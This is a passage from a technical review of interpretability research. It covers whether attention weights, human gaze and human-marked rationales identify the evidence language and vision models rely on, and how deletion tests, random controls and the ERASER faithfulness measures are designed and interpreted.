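In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on networks that read a text in both directions before applying attention.

Jain and Wallace also used an input lesion, measuring how much deleting each word changes the output. They ranked the words by this change and by attention weight, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average $\tau$ was about 0.30 for film reviews, between 0.05 and 0.14 for posts about hockey or baseball, and at most 0.44 on any dataset. Importance scores from gradients agreed with the deletion results better than attention weights did on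 almost every dataset. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts contain many unimportant words whose ranking is arbitrary, which lowers $\tau$, but this should have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion too.

To test the second expectation, they kept the vectors fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the network put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006, and a set of weights concentrated on "was" gave the same score as the original. They could often find weights that were almost as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis.

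In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the first result convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, so no trained network had produced them. Finding another set of weights also doesn't make the original set a false explanation, since a prediction can have several explanations.

They also pointed out that some of the datasets couldn't settle the question. When they forced a network to give every word in a news story the same weight, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) was 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. Shuffling the weights will change little when the network does almost as well without learning them. On datasets where attention was more useful, they trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This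 worked, though the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then passed the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights from the network trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation must be plausible to people, for example by matching the words they would mark as reasons, or faithful to how the model reached its answer. Only faithfulness concerns what the model relies on, and neither team had tested it by removing the most attended parts as a group.

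### Zeroing the highest weight and a random one

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this by removing attention weights inside trained classifiers. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, which is a lower bar than ranking the words of the text. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some applied attention to words and others to sentences. The procedure was as follows:

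1. Run the model and record its attention weights and its probability for each class.
2. Set one weight to zero and rescale the others so that they again add up to 1.
3. Recompute the output, leaving everything before the attention layer unchanged.
4. Repeat from the original weights, this time zeroing a randomly chosen weight instead of the highest.

If the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, zeroing the highest and rescaling the others to sum to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the average vector would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, and the model's output might be erratic.

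Serrano and Smith measured the change in output by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities of class $k$ before and after the removal, and $m_k$ their average. Then

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

which is zero when nothing changes. They subtracted the divergence for the random weight from the divergence for the highest weight.

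The difference was positive for the vast majority of texts, so removing the part with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. Where the difference was negative, it was nearly always close to zero, and the two weights tended to be similar. These results support using attention weights to rank parts of the input by importance. However, the difference was also close to zero for many texts in which the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, so removing a part with a much larger weight often had hardly any more effect.

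Serrano and Smith also counted how often zeroing an attention weight changed a model's decision. In models that applied attention to sentences, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision and zeroing a random one did not in 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. These models typically applied attention to ten or fewer sentences, so a single removal could take away a good part of the text. Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is part of the reason decisions rarely changed, since any one of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sport.

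To deal with redundancy, they removed weights one after another until the decision changed, using four orders:

- from the highest attention weight down;
- at random;
- by gradient, meaning how much the probability of the model's decision would change if the weight changed slightly;
- by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

A better ranking should change the decision after fewer removals. The attention order often did better than the random order, but in many cases it did clearly worse than the gradient order. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before applying attention, the gradient order changed the decision after fewer removals more often than the attention order did, by a ratio of at least 1.6 to 1.

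A redundant text requires many removals in any order, so needing many removals is not in itself evidence against a ranking. The comparison with the gradient is more informative, because both orders face the same redundancy. The gradient had an advantage, since it measures sensitivity to the weights that the test removes, but the comparison still shows that removing smaller sets could change the decision and that attention missed those sets. Attention was better at choosing a single item. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the top item by attention changed more decisions than removing the top item by gradient. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

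### Zeroing a weight and deleting a word

Serrano and Smith lesioned the model by zeroing attention weights, and left its input intact. Most of their models have an encoder before the attention layer that mixes information between neighbouring words. In "a superb film", the vector for "film" may therefore carry some of the meaning of "superb", which remains when the weight on "superb" is zeroed. Deleting the word removes its meaning from every vector, but also changes the vectors of the surrounding words and all the attention weights. A word can therefore be essential to the model's output even if zeroing its weight has no effect.

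Comparing encoders supports this account. In some models with recurrent encoders, which can carry information across a whole text, the decision did not change until nearly every attention weight was removed. Decisions changed sooner with convolutional encoders, which combine only nearby words, and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, removing weights in order of attention worked about as well as removing them in order of gradient, or better. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) similarly found that in every model it tested, attention agreed better with the importance of the internal vectors than with the importance of the input words.

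Testing whether a model relies on a highly attended word requires deleting the word itself, because information about the word spreads to its neighbours inside the model. The same is true of image patches in a vision-language model.

### Random and lowest-first controls

Serrano and Smith's random order is a control that measures the damage any removal does. If highest-first removal does no more harm than random removal, the ranking contains no useful information about what the model needs. Lowest-first removal tests the other end of the ranking. If removing the bottom quarter does as much harm as removing a random quarter, the ranking has put important parts at the bottom. Serrano and Smith did not remove weights from the bottom up, so their results don't show whether the model could do without the least attended items.

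Some researchers compare only the top of a ranking with the bottom, which makes a mediocre ranking look good. Suppose a photograph has ten regions, five of them blank. Hiding the region with the object lowers a model's accuracy by 40 points, hiding any of the other four non-blank regions lowers it by 5, and these drops add up when several regions are hidden. One ranking is perfect, and another puts the blank regions last but orders the rest at random.

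| Two regions hidden (invented losses, in points) | Perfect ranking | Ranking that only puts blank regions last |
|---|---|---|
| The two highest-ranked | 45 | 24 |
| Two at random | 12 | 12 |
| The two lowest-ranked | 0 | 0 |

The second ranking identifies only the blank regions, although its loss of 24 points against 0 makes it seem to identify what the model uses. Hiding two regions at random causes an average loss of 12 points, half of that 24. The perfect ranking exceeds this random control by 33 points, and the second ranking exceeds it by only 12.

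A random control should also resemble the chosen parts in everything except their rank:

- **Amount.** It should remove the same number of words or the same area. Matching the number of regions is not enough if they differ in size.
- **Contiguity.** A single block can hide a whole object, while the same area in scattered squares leaves part of everything visible. If the chosen regions form a block, the random ones should too.
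- **Position.** Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, so a random patch at the edge is an easy control to beat.
- **Kind of word.** Random draws from English text often land on words such as "the" and "of". If a ranking favours adjectives, the control should remove other adjectives. Otherwise the test may show only that adjectives matter more than articles.

The chair experiment described earlier followed this principle by comparing the part that a speaker had mentioned with another part of the same chair.

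The random removal also needs repeating, because a single draw can mislead. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied attention heads, the parallel units in a model that each compute their own attention weights. In one test, they forced a set of heads to attend to the image region with the correct answer and then to a wrong region, and measured the difference in the probability of the correct answer. Twelve sets chosen by their attention scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while single random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84. A researcher with one random set could therefore have found that it scored below all twelve chosen sets or above them all.

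They therefore drew at least 20 random sets for each chosen set. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the chance of such a high rank when the choice is no better than random is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With a single random draw, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, which is no evidence. It falls to 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.004 with 250. These experiments altered the model rather than the image, but the same arithmetic applies to removing random regions or words.

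### Attended regions in vision-language models

In the masking test of *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, described earlier, masking the most attended regions lowered the model's accuracy on V* Bench by 47.3 points, against 6.1 points for random regions. But the random masks matched the attended regions only in number. V* Bench asks about fine details, so if the attended regions formed a block over one small object, scattered random masks would rarely hide it. The experiment also didn't test masking the least attended regions first, so it doesn't show whether the model could do without them. The attention map also differs from ordinary attention weights because it comes from an added component, which the team rewarded during training for matching another vision-language model's map of where the image fits the text. Masking the most attended regions may therefore have had such a large effect because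 that other model was good at locating the object in question.

*AnswerMap* (2026), from September, compares several rankings under the same deletion test. Its own method cuts an image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows each band to the model alone, and asks whether what the question refers to is there. If $p_i$ is the model's probability of "yes" for row $i$ and $p_j$ its probability for column $j$, the square where they cross scores

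$$M_{ij} = p_i\,p_j$$

This method takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion, which needs one run for each of the 64 covered squares and one for the intact image. This method also ranks regions by whether they are sufficient, whereas occlusion ranks them by whether they are necessary, which redundancy can hide.

For each ranking, the researchers turned the top eight squares (12.5% of the image) grey and asked the model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the question again. They used only questions it had answered correctly from the whole image. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and how they relate.

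| Squares deleted | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Top squares by AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Top squares by occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Top squares by attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Top squares by attention combined across layers | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random squares from anywhere | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Random squares outside every method's top squares | 3.3% | 2.7% |

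On TextVQA, removing the regions ranked highest by attention combined across layers changed nearly three times as many answers as removing random squares outside the top regions, but hardly more than removing random squares from anywhere. The second control is fairer. No method ranked the outside squares highly, so removing them is similar to removing the lowest-ranked parts first. On GQA, removing the top regions of either attention map changed no more answers than removing random squares from anywhere.

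Greying AnswerMap's eight squares changed six and a half times as many answers as greying random squares on TextVQA, and five times as many on GQA. Blurring the squares instead gave almost the same results on TextVQA. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less secure, at 4.6 points for this model on TextVQA but less than one point for each of three others, so its main advantage over occlusion is speed. The eight squares didn't have to touch, and the random squares matched them in number but not in arrangement.

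Another experiment in the paper shows that the effect of deleting random squares depends on the question. The deletions changed the model's answer only 1.4% of the time when it had correctly said that an object was present, but 11.2% of the time when it had said "yes" about an object that wasn't there. A control run on one set of questions therefore can't serve as the baseline for another.

### Feeding a model words in the order of human gaze

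None of these deletion tests used a ranking from people. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) tested such a ranking in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, using recordings of 12 people's eye movements. The participants read 400 sentences from film reviews while judging their sentiment, and 407 sentences from Wikipedia while looking for a relation, such as a link between a person and a place. The team averaged the total time readers spent on each word.

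They then took versions of the language model BERT that they had trained for each task, and fed them the words of a sentence gradually, starting with the most important. After each addition they recorded the probability of the correct label. This is a removal curve run in reverse, and a good order makes the probability rise early. They compared human gaze with several other orders:

- a random order;
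- the frequency of each word in English;
- the E-Z Reader, an established model of human eye movements in reading;
- attention flow, which traces attention weights back through all the layers of a large language model;
- relevance scores from two small networks trained only on the task.

On both tasks, the two small networks gave the best orders, and word frequency did worse than the random order. For sentiment, human gaze was about as effective as the E-Z Reader, which has no information about the task. For relations, gaze was the best order after the two small networks. The attention-flow orders from different language models performed similarly to one another on both tasks.

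The difference between the tasks makes sense. Someone looking for a relation needs names, which are often long or unfamiliar and attract the eye anyway. For sentiment, the decisive word may be a short adjective that a reader takes in quickly. One of the small networks tended to rank adjectives first, while most of the other rankings began with nouns.

Brandl and colleagues suggest that the small networks did well because their rankings were sparse, with most of the importance on a few words. They measured this by entropy. If $a_i$ is a word's share of the total importance in a sentence, the entropy in bits is

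$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i$$

and $2^H$ is roughly the number of words among which the importance is spread.

| Ranking | Entropy, sentiment | Entropy, relations |
|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 3.44 | 3.38 |
| BERT attention flow | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Small convolutional network | 2.93 | 2.98 |
| Small attention network | 2.16 | 1.81 |
| Equal importance for every word | 4.09 | 4.09 |

On the sentiment task, human gaze was spread over the equivalent of about 11 words, while the small attention network's scores were spread over four or five. A ranking that singles out the few decisive words raises the probability immediately, which also raises the rest of the curve.

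Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the test uses only the order of the words. Sharper scores in the same order would produce the same curve. More likely, gaze reflects many things besides the task, such as the length and rarity of a word, so words that are merely slow to read can rank as high as decisive ones. The small networks had also learned only the task, as Brandl and colleagues point out.

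The small networks ranked the words most usefully, but their scores agreed with human gaze much less than attention flow did. Similarity to human reading was therefore a poor guide to which words BERT needed. The experiment tested only BERT, and showing that people rely on the words they look at longest would require giving them the same partial sentences.

### Agreement between attention and fixations

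Christian and colleagues compared the models' attention with human gaze without removing any part of the image. They trained four models to write captions for the two tasks their viewers had done, describing a photograph and saying what a person in it was paying attention to. The models combined two kinds of image encoder with two kinds of decoder, the part that writes the text. The researchers expressed each model's agreement with gaze as a percentage of the agreement between viewers.

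Models with an LSTM decoder, an older recurrent design, reached 81% to 89%, while those with a transformer decoder reached 47% to 74%, even though the team had picked the one of 32 transformer heads that agreed best with gaze.

Each model divided the image into 196 patches. Human gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26 of them, depending on the task, while the LSTM decoders spread their attention over about 195. Their maps could still correlate highly with gaze because a rank correlation compares only the order of the patches. A patch with a weight of 0.0052 ranks above one with 0.0050, just as it would if the weights were 0.5 and 0.01.

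When the weights are this even, the decoder receives almost the plain average of all the patches. Equal weights barely affected Wiegreffe and Pinter's news classifiers, so setting every weight to 1/196 might well leave the captions unchanged. Christian and colleagues note that diffuse maps may agree better with gaze because they also cover the places people look at while exploring. On the description task, a simple program that marks visually prominent parts of an image, and writes no captions, agreed with gaze about as well as the best of the four models.

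Thus, even when agreement is high, the model may not need the regions that people look at, and people may not need all of them either. To test this, researchers could hide the most fixated patches, and comparable patches elsewhere, from both the models and new viewers.

Heads that attend strongly to the right part of an image may still not affect the answer. In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag selected sets of heads that attended to the region a prompt referred to, then blocked them from attending to the image at all. If the heads had been selected by their attention from the last word of the prompt, blocking them did no more harm than blocking random heads in the same layers. But blocking heads selected by their attention from the words naming the object lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.12, more than blocking any of 250 random sets did.

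## Testing the words that people mark as evidence, from 2019

Neither attention weights nor human gaze reliably showed which words a model needs. People show more directly what they regard as evidence when they mark it in the text, and by 2019 researchers had collected these markings, called rationales, for many kinds of text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven such collections into one format. It also proposed standard measures of how closely a model's rationales match people's, and of whether the model depends on the words in its own rationales.

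### The ERASER benchmark

The seven collections cover film reviews, claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER), yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), reading comprehension (MultiRC), multiple-choice questions that need common sense (CoS-E), reports of clinical trials, and SNLI sentence pairs with marked words (e-SNLI). Average text length ranges from 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a sentence pair to 4,761 for a trial report. People agreed fairly well on what to mark in the six collections where the team could measure agreement. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

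People can agree on the words they mark and still leave other evidence unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues expected rationales to contain enough evidence to support the label, but not always all the relevant evidence. For the film reviews, BoolQ and the clinical trials, they therefore collected new marks covering all the evidence in at least some of the test texts.

The two lesion measures use the model's probability for the class it predicts from the full text. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the rationale, $x \setminus r$ the text without the rationale, and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability of the predicted class $j$. Then

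$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose the invented film review from earlier reads "A superb film with a cast I loved", and people mark "superb" and "loved". The model scores the full review 0.95, the review without the marked words 0.55, and the marked words alone 0.93. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02.

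Both measures are drops in probability, so a good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better, and some later papers make it so by subtracting the drop from 1. The marked words in the review would then score 0.98. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) and *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) both do this. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) keeps the original direction, so readers need to check which direction each paper uses before comparing figures.

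Some models give every word an importance score instead of selecting a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the drops, as Samek and colleagues did for images with AOPC. They averaged sufficiency in an equivalent way. They also scored random rankings, averaged over ten runs.

The table gives the film review results for one BERT-based model and four rankings of the words in the reviews. Agreement with people would be 1 if every word they marked ranked above every unmarked word.

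| Ranking | Agreement with marked words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed with people best on five of the seven collections. LIME agreed with people hardly more than a random ranking did, but it had the highest comprehensiveness on six collections, meaning that removing its top words lowered the model's confidence most. LIME may have an advantage in this test because it builds its ranking by altering the text and recording the model's output.

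The film reviews show that a ranking can be faithful to the model without being very plausible to people. But DeYoung and colleagues used their lesion measures to test the faithfulness of only the models' own rankings. They used the human rationales as the standard for agreement and didn't test whether models relied on those rationales.

### Lesion results for human rationales

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran that test on four of the ERASER collections (film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI) and two others, film-review snippets (SST) and Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks (WikiAttack). They trained two simple classifiers (logistic regression and a random forest), an LSTM, and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each collection. They then removed either the marked words or all the other words and measured the change in each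 model's confidence.

Human rationales often did not score well on both measures, which they should have if they were a gold standard. Their comprehensiveness was about 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, and much lower for the simple classifiers. Keeping only the marked words lowered RoBERTa's probability by 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC. On five of the six collections, the marked words were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the logistic regression or the random forest.

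Some of these differences come from what a model predicts when it has no evidence. One WikiAttack comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", contains no attack, so people marked nothing in it. RoBERTa also predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so the empty rationale got a nearly perfect sufficiency score of 0.971 on the reversed scale.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each drop with the drop from the full text to an empty one, which they call the null difference. If $N$ is the null difference, and $C$ and $S$ are the drops that ERASER calls comprehensiveness and sufficiency (with negative drops counted as zero), their corrected scores come to

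$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{S}{N}$$

NormComp and NormSuff are both limited to between 0 and 1, and higher values are better. The invented review scored 0.50 when empty, so $N$ is 0.45, NormComp is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89, and NormSuff is 1 − 0.02/0.45 = 0.96. An empty rationale now always scores zero. The correction is less reliable when $N$ is small, because a tiny change in probability can change the score a lot. Logistic regression often gave its chosen class a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7 on SST, and its corrected scores on that dataset were very high.

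After the correction, the weaker models no longer appeared to do better on sufficiency. In FEVER, removing the marked evidence had affected RoBERTa more when the evidence refuted a claim than when it supported one. The correction closed this gap, so it probably arose because the model tends to answer "supports" by default. Similar gaps remained in the film reviews and MultiRC, where the marked words mattered more for negative reviews and false answers. The scores could keep changing during training after accuracy had settled, so small differences between models or methods mean little.

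To find out what the rationales contained, the team moved random words from them back into the rest of the text, in steps of 5%, and tracked both corrected scores as the rationales shrank.

| How the score for keeping the rationale falls | How the score for removing it falls | Likely property of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | Brief, with little to spare |
| Slowly | Fast | Redundant |
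| Slowly | Slowly | Padded with irrelevant words |
| Fast | Slowly | Words that work only together |

In the invented review, removing "loved" from the rationale leaves "superb", which probably still supports the label by itself. But "loved" is now back in the rest of the text, where it restores the score to 0.93, so comprehensiveness falls from 0.40 to 0.02. Carton and colleagues found this redundant pattern in film reviews, SST and WikiAttack. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the marked words depended more on one another, which makes sense for tasks that require connecting two pieces of text. For FEVER, both scores fell fast. Under the team's own scheme, this indicates a brief rationale, although they describe it as irrelevance.

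### Accuracy on the marked words alone

A model can lose confidence and still answer correctly, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. When RoBERTa was given only the marked words, its confidence, measured as a probability, fell by 0.15 on MultiRC and by nearly the same amount on SST, but its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST. If a model is more accurate on the marked words alone, some of the unmarked words must have led it to wrong answers, so it is sensitive to text that people considered irrelevant.

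In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) compared a BERT model trained only on full texts with one trained on both full texts and human rationales.

| Collection | Full text | Marked words alone, after training on full texts | Marked words alone, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% | Well above the full-text score |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% | Slightly above |
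| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% | Nearly 100% |

The first model may do badly on the marked words because it was not trained on shortened texts, so the third column probably understates how much evidence those words contain. The last column may overstate it, because the choice of words can reveal the label. The e-SNLI instructions allowed people to mark words only in the hypothesis for a neutral pair, but required at least one word from the premise for entailment and from both sentences for contradiction. A model that receives no words from the premise can therefore answer "neutral" without understanding the sentences. The team suspects that this leakage explains the near-perfect score. The actual amount of evidence should lie between the two columns, but for e-SNLI that range is too wide to be useful.

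A small part of the true evidence can also pass the sufficiency test for a trivial reason. *Learning What Matters* (2026) used chains of records that together determine an answer. When only a small part of a chain was visible, the model often copied the one value it could find.

The 2021 team next corrupted the MultiRC rationales to see which errors matter. BERT still did better on a rationale than on the full text until about 40% of the marked words were missing. Doubling a rationale's length with unmarked words did much less harm. Marking too few words is therefore more damaging than marking too many, at least for this model. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a rationale had to keep more than 90% of its words for BERT to do better on it than on the full text.

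BERT's accuracy on MultiRC was 5.8 points higher with the rationales than with the full text, but it did worse on some questions. It answered 26% of the questions wrongly from the rationales, and it had answered 27% of those correctly from the full text. So about 7% of all questions went from right to wrong, and about 13% must have gone from wrong to right to produce the overall gain.

### Sufficiency and training on rationales

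If the marked words contain useful evidence, training a model to focus on them might improve it. Carton and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. The best raised accuracy by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, where the gain was not statistically significant. The gains were largest where the ordinary model had done better on the marked words alone than on the full texts, but three datasets are too few to establish that this difference predicts the gain.

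Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, measured how sufficient the marked words were in six collections, using four small language models, including BERT. They used ERASER's sufficiency measure in its original direction, but with the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one. They then trained each model with a second goal of placing its attention on the marked words, and expected this to help most where those words were most sufficient.

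The evidence for this was weak. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency and improvement was −0.49, in the expected direction, but with only six collections this could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.33$). The other models showed little or no relationship. Training on rationales helped in some cases, most clearly when BERT had to recognise arguments about topics absent from its training data. Its F1 score rose by 14% on those topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. The other three models did worse on average on the unfamiliar topics after the same training. Sufficiency also did not predict how well a model could learn to identify the marked words.

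On the unfamiliar topics, the BERT model trained with rationales did best on texts where the rationales seemed least adequate, which the team had not expected. It was right on 95% of the texts with the highest sufficiency values (the top tenth) and 33% of those with the lowest. A high value means that the marked words alone were a poor substitute for the full text.

Much of this probably follows from the formula. Sufficiency here is the probability of the correct label given the full text minus its probability given the rationale. A score above 0.5 is possible only if the full-text probability is above 0.5, which in a task with two labels means the model is right about the full text. A score below −0.5 is possible only if that probability is below 0.5, which means the model is wrong. Kamp and colleagues observed exactly these thresholds. The argument strictly applies only to the model whose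 probabilities went into the score, but a version trained with rationales is likely to be right about many of the same texts.

They propose renaming the measure "contextual impact", because it measures how much the unmarked text changes the model's answer. The name is sensible whatever the reason for the pattern. A value near zero can mean that the marked words are strong evidence, or that neither they nor the full text gives the model much information.

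### Different evidence or incomplete marks

When a human rationale scores badly, the model may be using different evidence from people, or people may have marked only part of what they used. Carton, Rathore and Tan give examples of both. In one WikiAttack comment with two insults, people had marked only one. Removing it lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, because the other insult remained. In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. People marked those two words as the contradiction, but when given only those words, the model lost almost all its confidence in that answer. The researchers attribute this to the model not having learned that the two words conflict, although an input of two disconnected words might also lower the confidence of a model that had learned it.

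Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested larger language models in the same way in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They masked words and counted how often the model's answer changed. For comparison, they also masked the same number of random words, and then the whole text. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B after further training on each task. In MedicalBios, the task is to identify a person's medical profession from a short biography.

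| Answers changed after masking | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words marked by people | 51.0% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| The same number of random words | 28.3% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Every word | 81.3% | 29.7% | 73.2% |

The model clearly relies on the marked words, since masking them changed far more answers than masking random ones. Masking the entire text gives a rough upper limit on how many answers can change. Masking the marked words reached about 60% of that limit on e-SNLI and FEVER, but only 30% on MedicalBios. The two other models that the team trained further showed the same contrast between datasets. Before this training, some models gave nearly the same answer to every e-SNLI pair. A removal test can't show which words these models relied on, because even masking the entire text changed almost nothing.

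Fayyaz and colleagues also compared people's marks with the models' own explanations. After training Llama-2, they identified the words important to its e-SNLI answers in two ways, by prompting the model to name them and by ranking words using gradients. The two methods matched people's marks about equally well, with F1 scores of 44 and 46 respectively. But masking the words the model named changed 33% of its answers, while masking the words ranked highest by gradients changed 46%. Explanations that match people's marks about equally well can therefore differ in how much the model relies on the words in them.

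The low share for MedicalBios fits either reading. In one biography, people marked "surgical training" and "MRCS", a surgical qualification, but not "SpR", a grade of hospital doctor. A person who could not see the marked words might still guess the profession from the unmarked ones. The model might be doing the same, or it might be relying on a detail of style that a person would ignore.

Showing the remaining text to new readers would help to separate these possibilities.

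| With the marked words removed | People can still answer | People can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model still answers | The marks are incomplete, and the model may be using what people left out. | The model is using evidence that people do not. |
| The model fails | People have other evidence that the model does not use. | People and the model both need the marked words. |

The top left outcome does not rule out a shortcut, because a text can contain both evidence that people use but did not mark and a clue that only the model uses. The researcher can ask the new readers to mark what they relied on, remove that too, and repeat until people do no better than guessing. If the model still does clearly better, it must be using something else. The researcher can also show people only the marked words. If people cannot answer from those words, the marks are incomplete, and the model's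 failure on them is not evidence that it differs from people.

Parts of this test have already been done. For *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), one person ranked the words of a passage by how much they helped predict its last word, and another guessed that word as the ranked words appeared. The words visible at the first correct guess became the rationale, so each rationale was enough for at least one reader. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) had people label disaster posts after seeing only a model's rationales. ERASER's rationales and most others come without such a check.

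A person's explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made, after the experimenters secretly switched the outcome. Someone who marks "superb" as evidence may have decided from the tone of the opening sentence. Hiding words is therefore a useful check, because it tests whether readers rely on them regardless of what the readers report.

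Another approach tests whether the unmarked words contain evidence that holds outside one collection of texts. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) replaced either the marked or the unmarked words in the training texts with random words and trained new classifiers on them. For one set of film reviews, the marked words were those that people had changed to reverse the review's verdict. They then tested the classifiers on other film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses. Replacing the unmarked words should lower accuracy on both if those words contain evidence of opinion that people overlooked, but mainly on film reviews if they contain only habits of film reviewers, such as using "horror" more often in bad reviews.

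| Change in accuracy, in points | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier (SVM), marked words replaced | −11 | −28.7 |
| Simple classifier (SVM), unmarked words replaced | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, marked words replaced | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT, unmarked words replaced | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The unmarked words helped the simple classifier on film reviews but not on Yelp reviews, as expected if they held mostly patterns specific to film reviews. BERT lost accuracy on both when trained on scrambled text, so for BERT the unmarked words may have included some evidence of opinion that also applies outside film reviews. The scrambled text could also have harmed BERT's training in other ways. When the team used words chosen by attention or gradients instead of human marks, the results did not match its prediction.

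Replacing the unmarked words also changes much more of a film review than replacing the marked ones, because most of its words are unmarked. Kaushik and colleagues trained a new classifier each time, so their results show what a model can learn from each group of words, but not which words an existing model uses.

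## Telling lost evidence from a damaged input, from 2019

A removal test takes evidence away and also gives the model an out-of-distribution input, so either change could cause a fall in the score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that labelled ImageNet photographs with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs damaged in the same way, and accuracy reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently held enough evidence to label most photographs, but the original network could not use it in that form.

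When a researcher hides a region that people marked and the model fails, the cause may be the damage to the picture rather than the missing evidence. Giving people and models the same damaged picture doesn't solve this problem, because a person sees a black patch as something in the way, while a network may treat it as part of the scene. The patch then disrupts the network more, which can make the network seem to rely on different evidence from people when it doesn't.

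### What to put in the gap

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so an experimenter who removes part of a photograph has to put something in its place, and every replacement introduces its own bias. Words are easier to delete, but deletion also introduces bias because it changes the sentence around them.

| Replacement | Possible bias |
|---|---|
| Black | It can look like an object or a pattern, and it removes little from a region that is already dark. |
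| Average colour | The flat patch has a visible outline, which may reveal what was there. |
| Blur | Coarse shapes and colours survive, so some of the evidence does too. |
| Random noise | The model may treat the added texture as evidence. |
| Generated infill | The generator may restore the missing evidence from context, or add evidence of its own. |
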